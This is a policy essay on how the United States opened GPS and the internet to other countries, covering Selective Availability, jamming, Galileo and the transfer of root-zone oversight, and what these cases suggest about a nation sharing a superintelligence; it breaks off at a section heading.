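# State-built technologies opened to the world, and what they suggest about superintelligence

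## What it means to open a national technology

Several technologies that governments built or paid for, partly for strategic reasons, are now used across most of the world. The Global Positioning System (GPS), a set of American satellites that lets a receiver work out its position and the exact time, has users in every country. The internet grew from research networks in the United States. The Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice varieties from the 1960s onward, changed farming across Asia and Latin America. Communications satellites and civil nuclear power also spread to other countries, on stricter terms. All of these are strategic technologies, meaning that states regard them as important to their military strength, economic position or influence over other states.

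If one nation builds a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, does the history of GPS, the internet and Green Revolution crops give reason to expect that the system would serve other nations too? The answer depends on what each technology's sponsor handed over, what it kept, and whether its reasons would also apply to superintelligence.

Of these cases, GPS best fits the label "state-funded". Brian Weeden, a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, describes it as a military programme from the start, which the US Department of Defense still largely funds and operates. For the internet, the Defense Department's research agency paid for the early network, and the civilian National Science Foundation paid for much of what followed. The early Green Revolution ran largely on private money. The Rockefeller Foundation financed the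 wheat breeding in Mexico and, with the Ford Foundation, set up the main rice institute in the Philippines. A foundation has no military advantage to lose by giving away seed, so the crops are weaker evidence than GPS about what a state does with a strategic asset.

### Superintelligence and sovereign superintelligence

In his late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A chess program doesn't meet this definition, however well it plays, because it is good at only one thing. Since September 2026, the term has also had a much looser official meaning in the United States, where an executive order directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Giella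 (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, the order uses the existing legal definition of AI, which is broad enough that a spam filter would arguably qualify. The question about other nations concerns only systems that would meet Bostrom's definition.

A sovereign superintelligence pursues goals in the world on its own authority, possibly with very long-range objectives. The term comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's reading guide to the relevant chapter, describes two other types: an oracle, which only answers questions, and a genie, which carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. In a country with malaria, an oracle would answer the health ministry's questions about the disease, and a genie would design a vaccine on request. A sovereign that had the population's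 health among its goals might plan and run an eradication campaign that nobody had ordered. According to the guide, the boundary between genies and sovereigns is a fine one, and each type could more or less imitate the others. Officials who talk about "sovereign AI" usually mean something unrelated, AI that a country runs for itself.

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) consider the first project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do essentially all the useful work that people do). If its builders can make the system follow chosen goals at all, the obvious arrangement is for the project's own governing board to have the final say on those goals. If progress from there to superintelligence were fast enough, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all rivals. It could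 then hand some power back, for instance by publishing the model, but MacAskill and Hadshar stress that this would be the project's choice. They also say that nobody yet knows how fast or how concentrated the progress will be. In the scenario they describe, though, the position of everyone outside the project depends on what the project decides to open, and "open" can mean several things.

### Access, capacity to produce, and control

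A village bakery illustrates three things people can gain when a technology is opened. A customer who buys a loaf has access, meaning she can use a service that someone else runs, but she can't bake the bread herself. A neighbour who goes home with the recipe and a jar of the sourdough starter has the capacity to produce, meaning the materials and knowledge to make, copy or improve the bread, though he has no vote on how the bakery is run. A member of the cooperative that owns the bakery may never have baked, but she has a share in control, meaning the authority to decide how the bakery works, whom it serves and on what terms.

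States can separate the three just as easily. The United States lets anyone receive the civil GPS signals, but it blocked Europe's attempts to take part in the system, as Weeden recounts, so Europeans had access without control. Foreign breeders who received Green Revolution seed had the capacity to cross it with local plants, but this didn't automatically give them a say in what the original institutes bred next. Control can also change hands without affecting access. When the US government gave up its contractual oversight of the internet's naming system in 2016, people abroad kept using the internet as before.

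These distinctions also appear in arguments about AI. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) identify four things AI companies mean when they promise to "democratise" the technology: spreading its use, development, profits and governance. Use corresponds to access, development to capacity, and governance to control. Seger and colleagues point out that these goals can conflict. If the public gets a real say over AI and prefers that some systems stay restricted, sharing control reduces access, much as voters may support legal limits on certain medicines.

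Sharing profits is different, because a person can receive money from a technology without using it, making it or steering it. A state can also benefit foreigners without opening the technology. Seger and colleagues give the example of a risky drug-discovery system that only a designated operator may run, while the resulting medicines go to anyone who needs them. A nation might "serve" others with a superintelligence in the same way, giving foreigners the output without access to the system.

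The capacity to produce a technology comes in degrees. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, list three things that a leading AI state could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. They put publicly released models under access, which seems slightly off, since a released model gives its recipients more than the use of a service. When a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, making it an open-weight model, anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it without asking. But this is still well short of being able to build the next model. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate of $78 million for the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and a developer also needs data and skilled staff.

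A share in control can be large or small as well, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) shows how fine the gradations can get. The proposal is for a treaty organisation that would build AGI and then superintelligence, and its author expects the specifics to be wrong. It hands out the different kinds of opening to different parties:

- Non-member countries that agree to stop training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that stays on its owner's computers. They would also get some equity.
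- Companies could buy equity in the project but would have no votes.
- Each founding member would hold one part of the encrypted model, and nobody could unlock the whole without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
- The United States would have 52% of the votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, while decisions about the system's goals, its deployment and the release of the model would need a two-thirds majority and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

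Under these rules the United States could settle ordinary business alone. The other founders could veto changes to the system's goals, but they could not change those goals on their own, because any majority would need the American votes.

### What a state loses by opening

How much a state gives up depends on both the kind of opening it grants and the technology itself. Four properties of the technology matter most.

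A technology is dual-use if it has both military and civilian uses. Opening it to foreign farmers or airlines may also open it to foreign armies, and how much the country that built it loses depends on whether engineers can separate the two uses. They partly can with GPS, because its satellites broadcast open civil signals alongside encrypted military ones. A drug-discovery program is harder to divide, because the same search that finds medicines can find poisons. Weeden describes how, for decades, some American officials tried to stop dual-use technologies from spreading while others tried to spread their economic benefits. His examples are nuclear power, cryptography and genetic engineering.

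A good is non-rival if one person's use leaves no less for others. *Public Goods*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts a grain of rice, which only one person can eat, with a Bruckner symphony, which any number can enjoy. Once a non-rival technology exists, foreign users cost its sponsor almost nothing. In the entry's example of who pays for such goods, Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150 to build. If they split the bill, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100, so each waits for the other and the station isn't built. If Bob instead values the station at 200, he builds it alone and comes out 50 ahead, and Sally listens for free. A state that wants a navigation system badly enough for its own forces is in Bob's position in this second case.

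Sharing a non-rival good can still do harm, because "non-rival" means only that one person's use leaves no less for others. If Sally is planning to rob Bob and finds the station's traffic reports useful, her listening takes nothing from the broadcast, but he still has good reason to mind. Sharing a dual-use technology can cause the same kind of harm, since an enemy can use the signal without weakening it and still make the sponsor less safe.

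Whether Bob can do anything about Sally depends on whether the good is excludable, meaning that its provider can shut particular users out. Land is excludable because its owner can fence it and call on the courts, while a streetlight is not. The state has to open a non-excludable technology to everyone, including adversaries, or to no one. With an excludable technology, it can choose who gets access, charge them, and attach conditions, so it gives up less by opening it. AI that runs on its owner's computers is plainly excludable. In January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues, ChatGPT was unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries.

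Neither property is fixed by nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts were non-excludable until digital technology changed that. It also separates the idea of a steam engine, which anyone can use once it is public, from actual steam engines, which are rival and excludable. In AI, a file of trained parameters is likewise non-rival, since copying it leaves the original intact, but the chips that run it are rival. A state that gives foreigners an hour of computing can't use that hour itself.

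Finally, an opening is revocable if the party that granted it can withdraw it. Revocability differs from excludability: the owner of a traditional radio station can't stop one listener from tuning in, but he can switch off the transmitter for everyone. Access is usually revocable, because somebody else runs the service. Dennis and colleagues observe that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as it likes. The capacity to produce is much harder to take back, since a farmer who has saved seed or a programmer who has copied a model no longer needs the giver. A state can also lose the power to revoke by accident. Seger and colleagues describe how this happened to a company in 2023, when Meta gave the parameters of its LLaMA model only to researchers it approved case by case, and the parameters leaked onto a public file-sharing network within about a week.

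A state takes less risk in opening a technology if it can later withdraw access, but that also makes the access less valuable to the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around shared AI benefits and suddenly loses them could end up more vulnerable than if it had never had them. A share in control can also be revocable if the machinery is on one member's territory and that member ignores the votes. Forethought tries to guard against this by proposing a project in which half of the data centres would be in the United States and the leaders of every founding country would hold a switch that could shut them down.

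## GPS: free access under one state's control

Foreigners have free access to GPS but no control over it, and from 1990 to 2000 the United States made the open signal worse on purpose. Its reasons for starting and stopping are easier to understand with a basic idea of how a receiver works.

### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite carries atomic clocks and continually broadcasts the time and details of its orbit. A receiver compares the time stamped on the signal with the time it arrives. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so a signal that took 70,000 microseconds came from a satellite about 21,000 km away. The receiver must then be somewhere on a sphere of that radius centred on the satellite. Three such spheres meet at two points, one of which is normally far out in space, so three satellites would be enough to locate the receiver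 if its clock were exact.

They would be enough if the receiver had an atomic clock too. A cheap clock that runs one microsecond fast makes every satellite seem 300 metres further away than it is. Luckily the mistake is the same for every satellite, so the receiver can treat it as one more unknown and use a fourth satellite to solve for it. Say the receiver is at (x, y, z), satellite i is at (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ), the receiver's clock is fast by b, and c is the speed of light. The distance dᵢ that the receiver measures is then:

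dᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Four satellites give four of these equations, enough to find x, y, z and b. Finding b also gives the receiver very accurate time, which Weeden thinks is probably worth more to the economy than the navigation. In *An Expurgated History of the GPS Revolution*, Parkinson (2023), the first head of the GPS programme, traces the four-satellite method to a secret US Air Force study completed in 1966.

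A GPS receiver picks up signals but doesn't transmit any. This suited the military because a soldier could use one without giving away his position. The same design made GPS non-rival because, as McLaughlin (1997) points out in *The Commercialization of the Global Positioning System*, it let any number of receivers use the system without overloading it.

The original GPS satellites sent an open signal, called the coarse acquisition code, and a more precise signal that the military encrypted so that only receivers with its keys could use it. In the mid-1990s the open signal was accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted one to 20 metres or better, according to *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a summary of research at RAND, an American policy institute. Military receivers of that period locked on to the open signal before switching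 to the encrypted one, so the Pentagon had a use for the open signal even if no civilians used it.

### The deliberate error and how users got round it

Much of the gap between the two signals was artificial. The US military added a random error, called Selective Availability, to the open signal. The Defense Department switched it on in March 1990, arguing that civilians didn't need better accuracy and that enemies could use that accuracy to aim weapons. The position shown on a civil receiver wandered in random directions and at varying speeds, up to about 100 metres from the true position.

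Civilian engineers could remove most of this error with a second receiver. Suppose a harbour authority puts one at a surveyed point on a pier, and it shows a position 60 metres east and 30 metres south of that point. The difference is error, and the authority broadcasts it by radio. At the same moment, a ferry's GPS receiver puts the ferry 2,060 metres east and 970 metres north of the pier. The ferry's equipment subtracts the broadcast error and gets a corrected position of 2,000 metres east and 1,000 metres north. A minute later the error may have drifted to 20 metres west, so the authority keeps broadcasting new corrections.

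This method, called differential GPS, works because the pier and the ferry receive signals from the same satellites and so pick up nearly the same error. Working systems usually send a separate correction for each satellite, because the ferry may have different ones in view. Differential GPS also removes some natural errors, such as delays in the upper atmosphere, so a corrected civil receiver could be more accurate than an uncorrected military one. Pace and colleagues put the remaining error at 5 to 10 metres or less. McLaughlin mentions a company that sold corrections by satellite and claimed an accuracy of about 40 centimetres.

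By January 1996 the US Coast Guard was broadcasting free GPS corrections for American harbours, and the Federal Aviation Administration was planning a wider service for aircraft. Weeden observes that one federal agency was in effect running a programme to undo another's. McLaughlin saw some sense in this, because free government corrections would discourage private companies from setting up their own, and the government could switch off its own stations in a crisis. Some American officials later hoped that GPS itself would similarly discourage foreign rivals.

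The error also hindered American soldiers. As the 1991 Gulf War approached, the Pentagon was short of military receivers and bought more than 10,000 commercial ones. It then had to turn off Selective Availability, which was meant as a wartime safeguard, so that its own troops could navigate properly, and did so again for the 1994 operation in Haiti. McLaughlin explains that commanders could do this because they judged both opponents incapable of using GPS against them.

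### Civil use before and after Korean Air Lines flight 007

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet military sites, and killed all 269 people on board. Two weeks later the White House announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once the system was operational, which it expected in 1988. Popular histories often trace civil GPS to the shootdown and say that President Reagan opened a secret military system to the world.

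But civil use was in the plans ten years earlier. The Space Review's *The origin of civilian uses of GPS* quotes the April 1973 memo in which William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, set up the programme and asked its designers to take civil users' needs into account. The July 1974 management plan provided for a navigation signal "in the clear" for both military and civil users. Parkinson recalls that his office offered the technical specification for receivers to the public from the start, and that students at Leeds locked on to the first satellite within 24 hours after it began broadcasting in 1978. In April 1981 the Defense Department announced in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official gazette, that civilians worldwide would get the open signal, with an expected accuracy of 200 metres.

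Weeden found no presidential directive behind the 1983 statement, and former officials from several administrations couldn't recall anything in the programme that changed because of it. He thinks it mattered because it made GPS famous as an example of American openness, in contrast with the Soviet Union, and because officials cited it for years in internal arguments as the founding commitment to civil users. Parkinson's account fits this. He says the early offer came with a warning that the signal was "not guaranteed", and he names Reagan's statement and the end of Selective Availability as the two events that secured an accurate worldwide service. The 1983 statement therefore made civilian access harder to withdraw, although it granted nothing new.

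When the Pentagon planned for civilian use of GPS, an earlier navy system, Transit, had already given it some idea of what to expect. The navy had coded Transit's signals to keep outsiders off, but released the codes in 1967 under civilian pressure. By 1983 Transit had nearly 39,000 users, of whom only 800 were military. The Pentagon also had a financial reason to want civilian users. In 1975 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which does research for the Pentagon, expected a military receiver to cost about $25,000, but thought the price could fall to about $7,000 if the Pentagon bought nearly 100,000 and so spread the high fixed costs. In 1993 the Pentagon bought almost 14,000 receivers for under $1,600 each, and McLaughlin gives civilian sales much of the credit. Electronics were getting cheaper anyway, so it is hard to say how much civilian sales lowered the price, but the military clearly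 gained from sharing a market with surveyors and sailors.

### Why the deliberate error ended in 2000

In the mid-1990s the White House asked RAND what to do about GPS, a military system with a growing number of civilian users. Pace and colleagues advised it to keep the civil signal free of direct charges and the satellites under American control. They also wanted the Pentagon to develop ways to deny the signal selectively to an adversary. They warned that if Washington failed to reassure foreign governments, it would encourage them to build alternatives.

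In *The Global Positioning System*, Pace, Frost and colleagues (1995) doubted that Selective Availability did much good. They calculated that GPS guidance would improve the accuracy of missiles like the Scud by 20 to 25 percent, which wasn't enough to matter much, and that missiles could get most of that gain even from the signal degraded by Selective Availability. GPS-guided cruise missiles worried them more. Their recommendations included having the Pentagon develop jammers for use in war zones.

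After nearly a year of contentious meetings, the Clinton administration adopted a similar approach in March 1996. It promised to end Selective Availability within ten years, with yearly reviews from 2000. The military was given that time to find other ways to stop enemies from using GPS. The administration also set up a board chaired jointly by the Defense and Transportation Departments. Most people in the industry expected the error to last until at least 2003, but Clinton ended it on 1 May 2000, and civil accuracy improved overnight from about 100 metres to between 10 and 20 metres.

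Aviation Today collected the theories that circulated online over the next few weeks. Some people thought Clinton wanted to undercut Galileo, the European Union's planned satellite system. Others pointed to a world radio conference in Istanbul or to Vice President Gore's election campaign. The magazine also raised the more mundane possibility, which it had seen nobody promote, that a military review had found the error no longer necessary.

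The official explanation is close to this last one. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton cited the benefits to transport, science and commerce, and said that the United States could now deny the signal region by region. At the White House's *Press Briefing* (2000) the same day, Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, said that the only thing delaying the decision had been whether the military could do this. He had ordered a study in December 1998, the final convincing test took place early in 2000, and he received the study's recommendation on 17 February.

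These dates support Money's explanation. The Pentagon began its study before the European Union formally created the Galileo programme in 1999, and events followed the order set out in the 1996 policy, which was to find a substitute before ending the deliberate error. Commerce and differential GPS explain why the government wanted to end Selective Availability, but not why it did so in 2000, since both reasons were just as strong in 1998. Without the new ability to jam GPS locally, the military would probably have kept objecting.

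The radio conference may still have affected the exact date. It opened on 8 May, a week after the announcement. StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2000) noted that the United States and Galileo's backers were competing there for the same frequencies, and concluded that Clinton had probably acted to help the American negotiators. Money denied it, though he agreed that the news would be welcome at the conference, and a Commerce Department official said that foreign systems were "not really a driver". Officials would have had good reason to say this whether or not it was true. There is also some room for doubt because, according to the briefing, the military had prepared its recommendation for a report due in October, and Clinton acted five months early. The conference could have sped up the final decision, but it can't explain the year and a half of study and testing that came before.

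### What the United States kept

Clinton gave foreign users a more accurate signal but no say in how the United States ran the system. The United States still owned the satellites and spent about $500 million a year on them. It kept the encrypted military signal, which only its own forces and selected allies can use. It also kept the right to deny the civil signal in a conflict. Money said that decision would go from the military commander up to the White House.

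Money refused to explain how regional denial worked, but the basic idea is simple: to block civil GPS in one area, the military has to transmit noise or false signals from somewhere nearby. The satellites can't do this because each one broadcasts to a large part of the Earth at once, so an error meant for one country would also reach its neighbours. Selective Availability had been worldwide for this reason. Weeden describes a newer military signal, M-code, that is separate from the civil ones so that American forces can jam everyone else in an area and keep navigating themselves. When a reporter asked about the Balkans, Money said that users in Berlin or Athens wouldn't notice.

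The United States also limited how well others could resist jamming. A receiver whose antenna has many small elements can ignore signals from a jammer's direction. Parkinson complained in 2023 that American arms-export rules allowed civil antennas no more than three elements, although engineers had known the technique for over 60 years.

After 2000 the Pentagon could still have turned the deliberate error back on. *Aviation Today* pointed out that makers of aviation equipment would therefore have to keep designing and testing for it. In September 2007 the US government announced that it would buy its next generation of satellites, GPS III, without the ability to add the error. Foreign users could rely on this more than on a promise, because a later president couldn't turn on a feature the satellites didn't have.

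### Free service and the hope of deterring rivals

Some American officials had a further reason to make GPS free and accurate. Weeden explains that if everybody used it, other governments might see no point in building their own systems, and the whole world would then depend on one the US military controlled. Many national security officials in the 1990s also assumed that only the United States could jam satellite navigation effectively in wartime.

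The same hope was a reason not to charge for the signal. Congress ordered a study of user fees in 1984, and the idea returned under President George W. Bush, when some Pentagon officials regarded civilians as free riders on the military budget. It never got far because fees would have deterred users and given other countries a reason to compete. The Soviet Union was already building a similar system, GLONASS, and McLaughlin notes that it made no attempt to keep civilians out. Closing GPS to civilians would have pushed them, and the companies selling them equipment, towards a Soviet alternative.

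Free GPS brought American companies customers. On the day Selective Availability ended, the White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and predicted that the market would double to over $16 billion within three years. In the best-known estimate of the total benefit, RTI International, a research institute, calculated in 2019 that GPS had produced about $1.4 trillion in economic benefits for the United States alone since the 1980s, with a range of $900 billion to $1.8 trillion. RTI relied partly on experts' opinions about what each industry would have used without GPS. It warned that measurement errors were likely and that readers should treat the figure as a "rough order of magnitude". The estimate covers civil use within the United States, so it doesn't show how much other countries gained, or how much the United States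 gained by giving them access.

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because free access to GPS gave it neither independence nor work for its space industry. European governments had been interested in satellite navigation since the 1980s, and the European Union set up the Galileo programme in 1999, after Washington had blocked both an international system and a share in GPS. Weeden writes that Washington's repeated attempts to talk the Europeans out of Galileo only strengthened their support for it.

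The argument then turned to jamming. The European Union planned to put Galileo's protected government signal on the same frequencies as M-code. It could then advertise the signal as jam-proof, since the Americans couldn't block it without also blocking their own. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, wrote to several European defence ministers to ask for help. Some agreed with him, but they didn't make the decisions about Galileo.

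The United States and Europe settled the matter in June 2004. Europe agreed to move its protected signal so that it no longer overlapped M-code, and both sides agreed that the open signals of GPS and Galileo would work together and stay free. The United States could again jam Galileo without jamming its own military signal. In return, it accepted that it would not be the only supplier. In a new policy that December, it lowered its aim for GPS from being the world's standard to being the leading military system and a competitive civil one.

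CAPS (2021), an Indian think tank on air power, similarly argues that the American power to degrade GPS, or deny it to whole regions, spurred the development of the Russian and Chinese systems as well. This seems right, though GLONASS is a weaker example than Galileo because the Soviet armed forces would hardly have relied on American satellites on any terms. Europe, however, worried about depending on Washington, and making GPS free did little to address that.

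### The Kargil and Brazil claims

People most often cite India as a victim of an actual cut-off. In the summer of 1999, India fought Pakistani troops who had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir. According to a widely repeated story, India asked the United States for GPS data, the Americans refused, and India decided to build its own system.

Accounts differ on what India asked for. ThePrint's *Born out of bitter Kargil lesson, NavIC was India’s answer to GPS* says India requested GPS data on enemy locations. C3S, another Indian think tank, adds the positions of India's own units. But GPS satellites broadcast time signals and don't photograph the ground, so they couldn't have located a Pakistani bunker. India also seems to have kept access to the ordinary signal. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air War at the Top of the World* (2012) describes Indian pilots using stopwatches and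 GPS receivers to bomb at night, and credits much of the air force's improvement to GPS-aided bombing from safer heights. Even Early Times, an Indian newspaper that repeats the claim of a refusal, says pilots flew with hand-held GPS sets.

The written evidence is thin too. Inside GNSS's *Legislative Situation in India Regarding Satellite Navigation* cites a *Times of India* article from 2014, fifteen years after the war, which said only that the United States had "reportedly" denied India information. Ajey Lele, a researcher at India's main defence institute, told a reader who asked about it that there was no official public information, only a few media references (Lele 2016). The United States may have refused something else, such as satellite photographs or access to the encrypted signal. McLaughlin's 1997 list of countries with that access doesn't include India. Either refusal could later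 have been retold as a refusal of "GPS data", but this is a guess.

India built its own regional system, now called NavIC. The government approved it in 2006, seven years after the Kargil war, according to The Planetary Society's *How India built NavIC, the country's own GPS network*. C3S quotes the director of an Indian space centre as saying that a country needs its own system because others can deny the service in a conflict, which is "a way of arm twisting". He could have held that view whatever happened at Kargil, because Selective Availability was still on in 1999 and it was public knowledge that the United States could withhold accuracy.

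Brazil is a more recent example. In July 2025, President Trump announced a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian goods, and his administration imposed sanctions on some of the country's supreme court judges. Reports soon followed that GPS might be next. Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* said that Washington had signalled possible restrictions on GPS, but named no source. *Could U.S. sanctions impact Brazil's GPS?* (2025), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS, passed on a Brazilian article that raised the same fear, and mentioned no American decision or threat. RNTF suspected that Chinese officials had sponsored the article, but offered no evidence. Two months earlier, RNTF's *Can China jam your GPS?* (2025) had summarised an article in *The Economist* which speculated that Trump or China might use satellite navigation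 as a threat. None of this shows that the United States planned to cut Brazil off. The satellites also can't exclude one country cleanly, so Washington would have had to jam Brazil from close by or degrade the signal for much of South America.

RNTF worried mainly that such fears, justified or not, would drive countries towards BeiDou, the Chinese system. Brazil's government set up a working group on a national alternative to GPS on 1 July, eight days before the tariff announcement, according to peq42's *Brazil working on its own GPS Technology*, a blog post and so a weak source.

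### Jamming and the rival systems today

Militaries do jam GPS regionally, and the jamming affects more people than the enemy. The New York Times (2025, reprinted by This Week in Amateur Radio) found that both American warships and Venezuelan forces had been jamming GPS in the Caribbean during their countries' standoff. Both militaries wanted to protect themselves from attack, but they also raised the risk of collision for passing aircraft and ships. In 2000, Money had described a scheme that would deny an enemy the signal while a civilian airliner kept navigating. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *GPS Interference over Venezuela* (2025) gives one reason airliners in the Caribbean fared worse than that. Many of them still depend on the oldest civil frequency, through receivers that are often 20 years old.

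The United States has also lost any monopoly it had on denying people the use of GPS. GPS signals travel 20,000 km and arrive so weak that it takes little power to drown them out. At a conference in 1994, an engineer from a receiver manufacturer showed a pair of home-made jammers not much bigger than a cigarette packet and claimed that they could block every civil receiver within 10 miles. By 2023, according to Parkinson, a hand-held jammer was on sale for $33. Spoofing, which means broadcasting false signals so that a receiver shows the wrong position, has spread as well. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's civil aviation agency recorded 36,253 cases of interference between January 2023 and September 2024. A separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month.

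Much of the interference in Europe seems to come from Russia. In early November 2026, it affected nearly all of NATO's eastern edge, according to RNTF's *GPS jamming hits almost all of NATO’s eastern flank in one day* (2026). On 9 November, about 80 aircraft over the southern North Sea lost GPS for some 20 minutes. HEXBIRD's *GPS interference over the southern North Sea, 9 November 2026* traced the source to sea level north of the Dutch island of Texel. RNTF's *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026) attributes it to a Russian ship, a plausible inference from the location data. So Russia probably disrupted a free American service that evening, and Washington had no part in the decision.

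Users can now also get global coverage from GLONASS, Galileo and BeiDou, and regional coverage from systems run by Japan and India. In 2025, only four of the 11 satellites in India's system could provide navigation, according to ThePrint. Many smartphones use several systems at once, which gives them a faster and more accurate fix and lets them keep finding their position if one system fails. In 2024 the US government's advisory board on satellite navigation warned that Galileo and BeiDou had begun to offer more advanced services than GPS and better protection against interference.

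Access to several satellite navigation systems protects a country well if one sponsor withdraws its service, but less well against jamming. This is partly because of the 2004 agreement, in which the United States and Europe put their open signals in the same or neighbouring frequency bands so that they would work together. Other countries followed. The military signals are separate, so, as Weeden points out, an attacker can jam all the civil signals together without jamming the military ones. A phone that uses four systems may therefore lose them all at once.

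## The internet and the end of US oversight of its naming system

The United States gave foreigners access to GPS but no share in controlling it. It opened the internet much further, in two steps decades apart. First, researchers working for the government published the designs that let anyone build a compatible network. Then, in October 2016, the government gave up its contractual authority over the internet's names and numbers.

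### How the network spread abroad

ARPANET, the network that the internet grew out of, carried its first message in October 1969, between two research centres in California. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) paid for the network, mainly so that the researchers it funded could share expensive computers. By 1973 ARPANET had links to Norway and London.

In 1974 two engineers on ARPA projects, Vint Cerf and Bob Kahn, published a method for joining separate networks into one. It developed into TCP/IP, the pair of protocols (rules for exchanging data) that the internet still uses. Under the Internet Protocol (IP), every connected machine has a numerical address, and data travels towards it in small packets. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) recovers lost packets. If the third of five is lost, the sender receives no acknowledgement for it and sends it again,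 and the receiving computer puts all five in order. ARPANET switched to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983.

The engineers published these rules in a free series of documents, and anyone could use them without a licence. ARPA also paid the University of California, Berkeley, to build TCP/IP into an operating system that many universities used. A university in Amsterdam or Seoul could therefore build a working network from its own cables and computers, improve the software and connect to everyone else. Foreigners could now produce networks themselves, whereas the open GPS signal had only let them make receivers. The American armed forces gave up little, because in 1983 the Defense Department moved its day-to-day traffic to a separate network.

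The National Science Foundation (NSF) took over as the main sponsor. From 1986 it ran a backbone of fast long-distance links, which at first connected supercomputer centres and later a growing number of university networks. The NSF limited the backbone to research and education, so companies that wanted to sell internet service had to build their own links. By 1995 they had built enough that the NSF shut down its backbone and left the traffic to commercial carriers. By then the internet consisted of more than 50,000 networks, over 20,000 of them outside the United States.

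Some officials had hoped that free GPS would keep the world dependent on an American system. It's hard to find a similar plan behind the spread of TCP/IP. In the late 1980s the US government told its own agencies to move to a rival set of protocols that international standards bodies were developing. TCP/IP won because it was free and already worked. By the time its strategic value was obvious, other countries had the designs and their own networks, and Washington couldn't have taken either back. So the US government was very generous in opening the protocols, but it didn't yet know how much it was giving away.

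### The root zone

Independent networks can run themselves, but they have to agree on names. If two organisations each ran their own version of .fr, a message to a .fr address might go to either of them. The internet avoids this with the domain name system, which converts names such as www.example.fr into numerical addresses.

Suppose someone in Lima opens a page at a Kenyan address, www.example.ke. Her internet provider's computer first queries a root server, which returns the addresses of the name servers for .ke. One of these returns the addresses of the name servers for example.ke, and one of those returns the address of the website. The provider's computer stores the answers so that it doesn't have to start from the root each time. It can keep the answer for .ke for up to two days.

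The root servers get their answers from the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains and the servers responsible for them. If Kenya's domain, .ke, disappeared from that file, the websites under it would keep running, but over the next two days most of the world would lose the ability to find them by name.

Authority over the list rested partly on habit, because the official version was whichever one the organisations running the root servers agreed to copy. Jon Postel, a computer scientist in California who had looked after the list for years under government contracts, showed this in January 1998. He emailed the organisations and asked them to take their copy from his computer instead of the government contractor's. Eight of the twelve did. Postel called it a test and reversed it within days, after the White House objected.

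Later that year the government handed management of the system to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new non-profit in California. The Commerce Department kept an oversight role through one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

### One change, before and after October 2016

Say the organisation that runs .ke wants to add a name server. Until the end of September 2016, the change went through five steps:

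1. The Kenyan organisation sent a request to ICANN.
2. ICANN's staff confirmed that the registered contacts for .ke agreed to it, and tested whether the new server answered correctly.
3. ICANN passed the request to NTIA, which checked that ICANN had followed its procedures and then authorised the change.
4. Verisign, the American company that also runs .com, edited the root zone file, added a digital signature and sent the file to the root server operators.
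5. The operators loaded the new file, and their servers began to include the new name server in their answers.

Since 1 October 2016, the request has skipped the third step. A subsidiary of ICANN now checks it, and Verisign makes the change without waiting for the government. According to NTIA's *Q and A on IANA Stewardship Transition* (2016), this was the only technical change in the transfer, and ICANN and Verisign had tested it for 90 days alongside the old system.

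### What the Commerce Department could block

NTIA called its role "largely clerical". It had no operational part in allocating numerical addresses or in maintaining the technical codes that protocols use. For names, it confirmed that ICANN had followed its own rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* (2016), a briefing for the US Congress, agrees that NTIA had no authority over ICANN's policies. NTIA did have the authority to refuse any change to the root zone file, including a new top-level domain, but it never used that authority.

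The daily work could fairly be called clerical, but the contract gave NTIA influence over ICANN, which might lose its main function if the contract went elsewhere. In 2005, when ICANN was about to approve .xxx, a domain for pornography, NTIA wrote to ask for more time after thousands of Americans had complained. ICANN delayed and later rejected the domain. When ICANN approved .xxx in 2011, NTIA said it was disappointed but let the change through. That November NTIA put the contract out to tender. In March 2012 it rejected ICANN's first bid as inadequate, then awarded ICANN the contract in July.

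The Congressional Research Service also describes US oversight as a "backstop" that let the government step in if ICANN went bankrupt or one interest group captured it. It is less clear whether Commerce could also have ordered Verisign to delete a country's domain against ICANN's wishes, because it never tried. The root server operators, several of which are outside the United States, might have refused to load the altered file, and other governments would have had a strong reason to set up their own root zone. The United States might have lost this power by using it against an enemy even once.

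### Why the United States gave it up

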